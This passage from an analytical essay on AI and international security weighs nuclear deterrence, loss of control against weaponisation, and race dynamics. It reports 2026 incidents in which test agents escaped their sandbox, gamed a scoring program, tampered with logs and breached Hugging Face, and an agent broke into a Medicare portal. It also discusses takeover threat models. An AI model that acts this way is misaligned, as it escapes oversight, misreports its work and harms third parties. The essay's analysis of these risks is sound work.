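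Pimpale makes a more concrete objection, which doesn't depend on new physics. He thinks the high cost of missile defence has protected nuclear deterrence so far. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender will always run out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. A country that was behind in AI could still build decoys, silos and submarines, but its richer rival could counter each one for less.

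The example assumes that interceptors become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold drop. With a tenfold drop, an interceptor would cost the same as a missile. That would still favour a state with a much larger budget, but it would fall far short of making retaliation hopeless, and cheaper interceptors would not stop smuggled weapons.

Pimpale's other proposals have similar gaps. Radar satellites can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine in some conditions, and laser satellites could detect a stationary one as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Tracking submarines continuously would take a fleet of underwater drones, which still have trouble operating on their own. He also imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Other countries would notice them going up and have years to respond, though he is right that a response might cost them more than the interceptors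 cost the leader.

The evidence therefore favours Fearon's view for the next several years, as long as the country under threat keeps its nuclear forces well maintained. It favours his view less if one state gets far ahead in AI and stays ahead into the late 2030s. Subnuclear dominance is easier to achieve because it does not require solving any of these problems.

### Whether leaders would use the advantage

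Even a government that could disarm its rival might decide not to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union, although its arsenal was small at first. Fearon doubts that many leaders would see enough benefit in a planned first strike to risk being wrong about it. Pimpale thinks the moral barrier to such a strike could weaken, because very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

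Rivals will probably not rely on a leader's restraint. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Americans may read this as a plan to protect democracy, but to a Chinese official it sounds like a plan to keep China permanently weaker. Coercion is also a much smaller step for a leader than an attack. A president who would never order a first strike might still mention during a dispute over trade or Taiwan that he could order one.

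### What AI can already do in cyber conflict

Hacking is the part of this argument that has been measured recently. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network at a median cost of $168 a run. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost less than $2 million. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra also supports the argument.

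This is strong evidence that cyberattacks on ordinary companies, and perhaps on infrastructure, will become cheaper. The size of the drop in cost is uncertain because the simulated network had no human defenders. One country may not hold the advantage for long, since recent Chinese models trail the leading models by only a few months on hacking tasks.

A disarming cyberattack would be a different kind of operation. The models in the test had hours to explore one network and could try again if they failed. An attacker trying to disable a nuclear arsenal would have to get into several systems that have no ordinary internet connection and stay there unnoticed. It would then have to disable them all at once, on the first attempt, for long enough to destroy the weapons. The 2026 results don't show that AI can do any of this. Even Pimpale, who takes the threat to deterrence very seriously, thinks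 it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. He worries instead that flaws of the kind Anthropic's Mythos can find might let an attacker confuse or delay the warning.

Partial success could still matter in a conventional war. Fearon says that if one side could remove all the enemy's hackers from its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications, it would fight at a great advantage, at least briefly. If both sides were good at hacking, war might become slightly less likely, because neither could be sure its own equipment would work when it attacked.

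### Why a weapon that does not work can still be dangerous

Governments act on what they believe about a rival's weapons, and they may be wrong. Suppose that, in a crisis over Taiwan, Washington and Beijing each believed that whoever struck first could destroy most of the other's missiles. Even if neither wanted a war, each would know that the other was under pressure to strike early, and so would have a reason to strike earlier still. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it is just as strong when both governments are mistaken about the weapons. Fearon thinks it is more likely than a deliberate plan to lead to a nuclear first strike.

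AI makes such mistakes easier to make because it is hard to see how far a rival has got. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists this among the most obvious differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Other countries can measure the tremors from a nuclear test, but a new model might sit in a data centre for months without anyone abroad knowing what it could do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage as dangerous, because it drives an all-out race whether or not it is true. The same belief could tempt a state to start a war before the balance of power shifted.

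A frightened government might also make its own nuclear forces less safe. Goldstein and Salib write that it could let more people order a launch, in case drones assassinated the president, or build a "dead hand" that fired automatically unless someone regularly told it not to. Pimpale expects pressure to rely more on launching as soon as a warning arrives, which leaves less time to discover that the warning is false. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* confidently predicts that no government will hand launch decisions to an AI, but still expects arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines to make war more likely.

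The rival would find it hard to calm these fears even if it had no such weapon. It could invite inspectors to look at its missiles. But to show that its AI could not find a submarine or break into a command system, it would have to let inspectors test the AI, and they might learn enough to copy it.

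## Which threat is worse: a rival's failure or its success

An escaped superintelligence would also endanger the country that built it, so a rival government has selfish reasons to prevent an escape, and its precautions benefit other countries too. It has no such reason to refrain from using a superintelligence as a weapon against another country.

### How the harms differ

An escaped system might kill everyone, but a conqueror usually wants something from the people it defeats, such as taxes or labour, and has to keep them alive to get it. AI could weaken that reason to keep them alive, since a state whose machines did most of the work would have less use for conquered workers. Even then, a government that only wanted obedience would have no need to kill a whole population.

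Somebody has to decide to use a weapon, and advisers may talk a leader out of it. A loss of control could do as much damage without any hostile intent, for instance if an AI system used up resources that people need. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that people flourish only in very specific conditions, so most goals that don't account for those conditions would turn out badly for them. They compare the situation to learning that superintelligent aliens with unknown intentions are on their way to Earth, able to enslave or annihilate humanity. People would be alarmed even without proof that the aliens were hostile. A foreign government is much less mysterious, because it consists of people who need the same air and food as everyone else and who have a record of past behaviour.

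Other governments can also bargain with a rival's leaders, who want trade and don't want to lose their cities. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might even help countries make binding commitments, which would allow new kinds of agreement. Nobody knows what an escaped system would want, and it would have no capital city to threaten. Some bargaining might be possible early on, while people could still shut the system down. But people and the system would then each have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. Once one side is far stronger, the weaker side cannot enforce a deal. The same is true of a deal with a state that has a strategic monopoly, because it would keep its promises only if its leaders chose to.

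Weaponisation would probably give more warning than loss of control. A state has to manufacture missiles and interceptors, and satellites can photograph the factories and launch sites. A cyberweapon would give much less notice. If recursive self-improvement went wrong, foreign governments might see nothing until copies of the system appeared on their own networks, and the developers might miss it too. Growing dependence on automation is slow enough for everyone to see, but that doesn't help if each country thinks it cannot risk stopping. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. Misuse depends on people's motives, who has access to the system and who is watching them. Institutions could do little about a released system that was able to overpower humanity and had the goal of doing so.

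Countries can recover from losing a war, as West Germany and Japan did when they became rich democracies within a few decades of 1945. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could create an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and that after a loss of control there would be no way to return to a safer arrangement. Only extinction is certain to be permanent. A dictatorship might last for centuries and still fall, and engineers might find and shut down an escaped system that never became very capable.

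A country's own AI would help much more against a rival's weapons than against an escaped superintelligence. It could find flaws in the country's networks before enemy hackers did, or design decoys for its missiles. It might also help track down escaped copies of a foreign system, but it might have similar faults if it had been trained in similar ways. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI that starts out aligned, pursuing the goals its developers intended, might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful systems that were not. Building the country's own AI would also create another system that could escape.

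### The argument that a rival threatens survival either way

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state can have good reason to oppose a rival's project without working out which threat is worse. Their argument has four steps:

1. A rival that races towards superintelligence will either lose control of its AI or keep it.
2. If it loses control, the survival of every state is at risk.
3. If it keeps control and the AI is powerful, it can use the AI against other states, so their survival is at risk again.
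4. Other states therefore have reason to stop the project in either case.

American officials would then not need to know whether a Chinese laboratory had solved the control problem, because neither answer would reassure them. Intelligence agencies would be spared the very hard job of finding out.

The claim about a rival that keeps control of its AI is the weakest part of the argument, because it infers what the rival would do from what it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states will not wait for a rival "to weaponize a superintelligence against them", as if any rival able to do this would do it. The best defence of this inference is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. A moderate leader may lose office, and by then other countries may be unable to do anything about the system, so a careful government prepares for what its rival could do. But preparing for an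 attack does not mean expecting one. The United States, for example, has been able to overrun Canada for over a century and has not done so.

The argument also leaves little room for outcomes between disaster and domination, though Hendrycks and colleagues describe one themselves. In one possible result of an American crash programme to build superintelligence, the United States gets ahead of China, avoids sabotage and keeps control of a recursion, but never achieves superintelligence or a superweapon. Global power shifts little. They still count this as a bad result, because Beijing would condemn the attempt as a severe escalation. The danger would then come from China's reaction rather than from the AI itself.

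A rival might also build superintelligence and gain only subnuclear dominance, or lose control of a system and recover it after serious but limited damage.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that the approach of superintelligence is an existential threat to "the power of everyone not developing it". This is easier to defend than a claim that it threatens their survival, since a country can lose much of its power and go on existing, as Britain did after 1945. Mowshowitz also thinks the set of outcomes that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is too pessimistic. He argues that war would follow only if other states took superintelligence seriously enough, before it existed, to risk everything over it. They might not notice how far the project had got, or might not grasp what it meant. He is unsure how states would react, but he thinks the danger is real.

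Even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about both cases, a government can't learn from their argument how likely either one is. A 1 percent chance of ruin and a 90 percent chance both threaten survival, but they don't justify the same risk of war. The probabilities of the two cases also matter because the same technical progress can raise one and lower the other.

### How better control can make misuse more likely

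Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "AGI" to mean a system much better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work, which is close to superintelligence. Such a system may take over if its developers fail to align it, but if they succeed, whoever directs it gains enormous power over everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued for this second danger in 2023 on the grounds that a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. An operator who wanted to conquer a neighbouring state could hardly carry out a long plan with a system that kept pursuing its own aims.

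Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this proves that alignment must increase misuse. In principle, developers could align a system with the interests of everyone who matters morally. A government's project is unlikely to aim for that, and an AI that served Beijing or Washington perfectly would not protect the other country's people. Even if a laboratory built a system for everyone's benefit, its government could order the engineers to retrain it.

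Whether alignment research makes misuse more likely in practice depends on the methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, another AI model makes the comparisons. Both methods can work with bad preferences as well as good ones, so an army could use them to train a model that planned attacks without objecting. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A small amount of further training can also remove a model's existing refusals. Corrigibility, a common safety goal, has a similar drawback, because a system that lets people correct its goals would also let them give it worse ones.

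Alignment comes in degrees, and partial success could be especially bad. A system might follow orders reliably enough to carry out one devastating attack, yet still be likely to escape later. A better outcome would be a system safe enough not to take over but too unreliable to run a conquest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match its operators' current goals, from dynamic alignment, where they continue to match as the operators' goals change. Dynamic alignment protects better against a takeover, but it is also more useful to an aggressor, who will need to change plans during a long campaign.

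Some measures might reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour compulsory risk assessments by outsiders, less competitive pressure, and research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable even when someone tries to trick it. Robustness and outside assessments would protect better against terrorists and careless companies than against a hostile government. A robust military AI would resist enemy hackers but still obey its own generals, and a state planning to attack its neighbours would be unlikely to let outsiders inspect the system. Reducing competition looks more promising between rival states, because each government would have less reason to cut corners or fear falling behind.

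Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung looked at only a few techniques, and they admit their conclusion is speculative. They also think alignment could be worth pursuing even if it always made misuse more likely, depending on how much each risk changed.

### When a rival's better control makes others safer

A short calculation shows when the benefit outweighs the cost. Both the formula and the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a rival is going to succeed in building superintelligence. Another state's expected harm is then:

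pL + (1 − p)uD

Here p is the chance that the rival loses control, and L is the harm to the other state if it does. The chance that a rival that keeps control uses the system with hostile intent is u, and D is the resulting harm to the other state. The model assumes that the rival causes no harm otherwise.

If the rival's engineers reduce p by one percentage point, expected harm falls by 0.01L because an escape is less likely. But it also rises by 0.01uD because the rival is more likely to have a system it can use. The other state is better off only if L is greater than uD.

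Let L be 100, D be 60 and u be 0.5, so that uD is 30. When p is 0.2, a possible escape contributes 20 to expected harm and possible hostile use contributes 24, for a total of 44. Cutting p to 0.1 changes these figures to 10 and 27, and the total falls to 37. Hostile use is the bigger threat in both cases, but the other state still gains when its rival gets better at control. An official can therefore fear weaponisation more than an accident and still have reason to hope that the rival's safety research succeeds.

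Now let D be 120 and u be 0.9, so uD is 108. The same improvement in control raises expected harm from 106.4 to 107.2, making the other state slightly less safe.

Since u is a probability and cannot be more than 1, uD can exceed L only if D does. However aggressive its rival is, a state in this model therefore has reason to prefer that the rival stay bad at control only if it thinks domination would be worse than a typical loss of control.

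Some people might think so because they would rather die than live under permanent tyranny. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could reason similarly about AI. A more ordinary reason is the belief that most escapes would be minor. Suppose one escape in five would be a catastrophe causing 100 units of harm, and the others would cause 5 each. The average harm, L, would then be only 24. With D at 60 and u at 0.5, as in the first example, cutting p from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise expected harm from 28.8 to 29.4. Two officials who agree about how terrible the worst escape would be could therefore still disagree about whether to welcome a rival's progress on safety, because they disagree about how often an escape would become a catastrophe.

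The formula treats control and intentions as independent, but a government may be more willing to threaten others with a system it trusts. In the first example, if better control also raised the chance of hostile use from 50 to 63 percent, the whole benefit would disappear. The formula also treats a system that nobody misuses as harmless, although fear of it might start a war.

### Why writers rank the threats differently

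Leopold Aschenbrenner worries more about a rival's success than its failure. In *Situational Awareness* he writes that the free world's survival will be at stake in the race to AGI. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he fears that China could establish a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world if it reached superintelligence first. In chapter summaries reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he also calls controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. But he thinks researchers can solve it, and he hopes an American lead would give them time. He doesn't expect research to make a victorious China less dangerous.

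This ranking depends on the country of the person making it. Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory, but a Chinese official who shared all his technical views could fear an American one just as much.

*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a different objection, that treating superintelligence as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that governments failed to eliminate several threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they put defending the nation ahead of protecting humanity. The objection is strongest if China isn't already racing, as Rendall and colleagues believe.

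Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: a rival might overtake the United States, the competition might start a war, or people might lose control of AI. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war. Losing control to something far more intelligent than people would be new, and they think it could be far worse. Scholars of international relations call the world anarchic because no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could become that authority, but if the system escaped its control, the system might take that position instead, and every state would lose.

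War is the third danger listed, and it requires neither an AI escaping control nor a rival's victory. It could break out before anyone had built a superintelligence. Because AI capabilities are so hard to measure, each side might go to war believing it had a good chance of winning. A state could also cause a war by taking drastic action to prevent either of the other two dangers.

Rendall and colleagues rank the dangers by how bad they could be, and don't claim that an escape is the most likely. In their 2025 paper, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call both risks severe without ranking one above the other, and they doubt that anyone could be trusted with an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity.

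The case for putting loss of control first is stronger while nuclear deterrence holds. If James Fearon is right that AI will not make a disarming strike possible, other countries would lose influence and perhaps some wars if a rival succeeded, but they would probably survive. D would then be well below the harm of a global catastrophe. A government could reasonably worry more about weaponisation if it thought most escapes would be small. Current tests cannot show whether that is true, because they involve systems that people can still stop.

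Other writers doubt that either danger is near. David Thorstad's doubts about accelerating self-improvement make superintelligence look further away, and slow procurement and production would delay any weapons it designed. General doubts like these do not change the ranking. If the rival has only a one-in-ten chance of ever building the system, both parts of the formula shrink tenfold, and the comparison between L and uD stays the same. But a government should then sacrifice less, and accept a lower risk of war, to prevent either outcome. A doubt about only one of the threats can change the ranking. Karl Mueller, for example, doubts that AI will start wars by itself, so he has more reason to worry about what governments would do with it.

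Rendall and colleagues reply that the stakes are too high to ignore the danger, even if it will probably never arrive. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares complacency about AI to driving towards a cliff and expecting to run out of fuel first. But they acknowledge that disbelief may have one benefit, since officials who think superintelligence is science fiction are less likely to start a war to stop it.

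## Cases between accident and attack

A country under attack from an AI system may not know whether it is facing loss of control or deliberate weaponisation. Some cases are neither, because a system can do serious harm abroad without permanently escaping its developers' control and without any state having ordered the attack.

### Five hard cases

When an AI agent breaks into foreign computers without being told to, no state intended the attack, so it isn't weaponisation. It is a serious malfunction if the developer can find the agent and shut it down, and a loss of control if copies keep running where nobody can reach them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, which suits this case better than a yes-or-no test. Its method for managing the risk focuses on where a system is deployed, what resources it can reach and what it is permitted to do.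 Because people decide all three, the list also helps a victim decide whom to blame.

The victim would blame the developer first. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state is not normally responsible for a private company's acts unless it directed or controlled them. But international law also forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory to harm another country. A government would have a weak defence if it knew that its laboratories' AI agents kept breaking out and did nothing to stop them.

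A military system might do exactly what its operators authorised and still horrify their leaders. For example, a navy's automated defence, authorised to fire on any drone that comes too close, could shoot down a foreign drone on the day the president is trying to end a crisis. If officers can switch the system off, nobody has lost control of it. The leaders didn't want this attack, but they chose the weapon and the rule it followed, so the case is closer to weaponisation. The victim would hold the state responsible, and the 2001 rules support that because a state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has said that people need confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it" (Washington Examiner, *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military*, 2026). That is hard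 to guarantee when leaders can change their minds faster than anyone can rewrite the system's instructions.

A state might also release an agent into an enemy's networks knowing it could never call the agent back. This would be deliberate weaponisation followed by a loss of control. The victim could reasonably blame the state for all the damage, including damage the state never wanted, just as if the state had released a contagious disease. If a lone employee released the agent, it would be a loss of control without weaponisation, provided the victim believed the employee had acted alone.

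If a group of officers seized a working system, it would still be under human control, but not by the people other governments were used to dealing with. The seizure would become weaponisation by a state if the group took power and used the system against other countries. Until then, it would be more like terrorists stealing a weapon. International law makes a similar distinction, holding a state responsible for the acts of a rebel movement that becomes its government. A country attacked with the system could not wait to see whether the coup succeeded, and its warnings might go to a president who no longer gave the orders.

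The last case is an accident inside a weapons programme. If an agent trained to break into American power stations escaped from a Chinese military laboratory, it might well attack American power stations. Beijing would have intended to own the weapon but not to use it. The escape would be a malfunction, or a loss of control if nobody could stop the agent, but the evidence in the United States would look just like an attack. Washington would hold the Chinese state responsible, with good reason, since it had built the weapon and failed to contain it. Washington would have to decide separately whether to treat the event as an act of war.

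Governments have lied about such accidents before. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat because the truth would have exposed an illegal programme. The Russian government admitted a military cause only in 1992.

### Two incidents of 2026

The two best-documented cases so far involve an agent acting without orders. In the first, OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack. The account below draws on OpenAI's technical report, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and the blogger Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's forensic findings.

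- In May, agents began using Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, to communicate with one another.
- In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to get out of their test environment.
- On 9 July, at 02:28 UTC, they took the first action that Hugging Face later recovered. Just over an hour and a half later they were running commands with full administrator rights on an outside machine.
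- On 11 July they entered Hugging Face's main systems, and on 13 July the company cut off their access.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible.
- On 20 July, OpenAI identified the agents as its own, and it said so publicly the next day.

About 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick its scoring program into accepting the cheats. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and its chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

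"Accident" is a generous word for it, though, because OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Negligence like this falls between an unforeseeable accident and an attack, and a victim can reasonably demand compensation for it without believing that anyone meant harm.

The second incident began earlier but took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

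- On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
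- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September.
- Nine days after the email arrived, word reached the prime minister's office. The government had made the breach public by 24 September.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese complained about how long disclosure took. He raised the matter with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who acknowledged problems with the company's procedures, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian article that relays BBC reporting.

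Australia treated the breach as a company's failure. In November it accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of such incidents. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that Albanese promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The review also proposed a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Under such a law, prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the break-in.

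### Why a victim cannot see intentions

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and still could not tell whose agents they were. Australia didn't notice the intrusion until OpenAI told it. A victim can study what an intruder did to its computers, but the attacker holds most of the evidence of intent.

Even there the evidence can be poor. The agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs, and 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but by late August the investigators thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

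The investigators, two from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI controlled what they could publish, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR has since called for outside experts to have much broader access, including the ability to run the models involved and study their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). A military laboratory would be unlikely to give a rival state's inspectors even six days of access.

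A rival's claim of accident is therefore very weak evidence by itself, because a guilty government would make it too. Suppose the victim thinks an attack and an accident equally likely, and that, to use invented numbers, an innocent government would open its records to inspectors 60 percent of the time and a guilty one 10 percent of the time. The chance that the rival attacked deliberately then falls to about 14 percent if it opens its records and rises to about 69 percent if it refuses. But four in ten innocent governments would also refuse, perhaps to protect military secrets, and would come under heavier suspicion as a result.

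How victims treat these claims also affects what other countries do later. If victims readily forgive accidents, a state can use an AI agent to attack and call it a malfunction. If victims punish accidents as harshly as attacks, a government that discovers its agent has caused an accident has strong reason to hide it.

### What would change between hostile nuclear powers

*US v China* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article by Cory Alpert, describes the Medicare breach as the first to raise the prospect of hostile actions by AI without a political decision behind them. Australia is an American ally, so its government could complain to OpenAI without suspecting Washington of ordering the breach. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese army, officials in Beijing would have found it hard to believe that Washington hadn't ordered it.

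Beijing might have asked Washington about the breach in early July. American officials could truthfully have replied that they knew nothing, because OpenAI had not yet found it. In September they would have had to admit that the agent was American, and Beijing would have had less reason to believe their next denial. The incident channel that the United States and China announced that month would let officials exchange messages faster, but they could only pass on what their companies had discovered.

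The target would matter too. The agent read program files on a statistics portal and created a small test file on its server. The same actions on a network that carried missile warnings could look like preparation for a first strike. Australia waited 12 weeks for an explanation, but a government that feared incoming missiles might have less than half an hour to decide what to do.

Past incidents give some reason for calm. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. India took two days to acknowledge the mistake publicly and refused Pakistan's demand for a joint investigation, but Pakistan did not retaliate. The missile carried no warhead, nobody died, and the two countries were not in a crisis. States also hack one another constantly without going to war, so Beijing might have taken a break-in for ordinary spying. A government that wants to avoid war may even find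 it convenient to accept a doubtful claim that an intrusion was accidental. Uncertainty is most dangerous when a government already expects an attack, because it will then read the intrusion as the start of one.

### The Chinese ship

People can also start a confrontation because an AI system has misled them. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that this nearly happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to an American intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials checked the report more closely.

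They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to study information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that decision-makers are used to trusting reports in this format.

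Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. His account and the other press coverage rely on a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The story is plausible but unconfirmed, and extinction would have required many further mistakes. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to an inspection, which found none. That dispute ended in angry protests, but a forced boarding in wartime would have been more dangerous.

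The incident meets neither definition, because nobody lost control of the chatbot or used it as a weapon. The United States would have been responsible for a boarding, because its officers would have ordered it. To China, the boarding would have looked like a deliberate American policy of seizing ships, and a later explanation that a chatbot had misread the cargo would have sounded like an excuse. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted Chinese analysts who responded mildly in the state-run Global Times, but they were discussing a boarding that never took place.

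### How officials chose when they did not know the attacker

RAND has tested how people might respond to an attack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts from RAND and other organisations. They played senior members of the National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president.

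The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. The story then moved forward a week, and the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

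In the first round, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with Beijing immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

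The players leaned towards more aggressive responses because they did not know whether more attacks were coming. Those responses would be a mistake if a rogue AI was responsible and they needed China's help. They also found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They asked for better ways to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and for a private channel to Beijing set up in advance.

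These results show how some American experts reason, but not what a government would do. The players had no real casualties to answer for, and nobody from the Chinese government was there to react. RAND's team also chose to emphasise loss of control when it wrote the scenario.

The players listed China and a rogue AI as alternative suspects, but a rogue AI could have escaped from a Chinese laboratory. In that case, Washington would need help from the government it held responsible, because the engineers who had built the system might know best how to stop it. If American forces had already moved against China during the first week, Beijing might refuse to let those engineers talk.

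## Race or pause: how the two threats change a state's incentives

A government has to decide whether to build superintelligence long before any attack. If it fears that its rival will use such a system as a weapon, it has a reason to build one first. Fear of losing control is a reason to slow down, because the government's own system could escape too, and haste makes that more likely. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to weigh the two fears.

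### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a prisoner's dilemma to set out the view they oppose. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

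In a trust game, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. A believable promise from the rival can therefore persuade a state to hold back. It would not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

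### Why a close race is dangerous

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of how rivalry affects safety. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team has some capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a team that avoids disaster is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, which runs from 0 to 1.

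Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the follower can win by choosing anything below 0.7. If the teams are total enemies (an enmity of 1), neither gains anything from the other's success, so the follower will reduce safety as far as it must to win. The leader can then stay ahead only by cutting its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.5, and if enmity is 0.2 or lower, it doesn't have to give up any safety.

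Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is just behind can see exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know the gap is less sure that giving up a little more safety would change who wins. American and Chinese developers publish test results and study each other's models, so they are closer to teams that know the gap.

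A newer result points the other way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can end up racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The results probably differ because of timing. Knowing the gap between them tempts both sides to cut corners in a single contest, but over a longer period each side needs to see that the other is still going slowly.

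### A model that includes both fears

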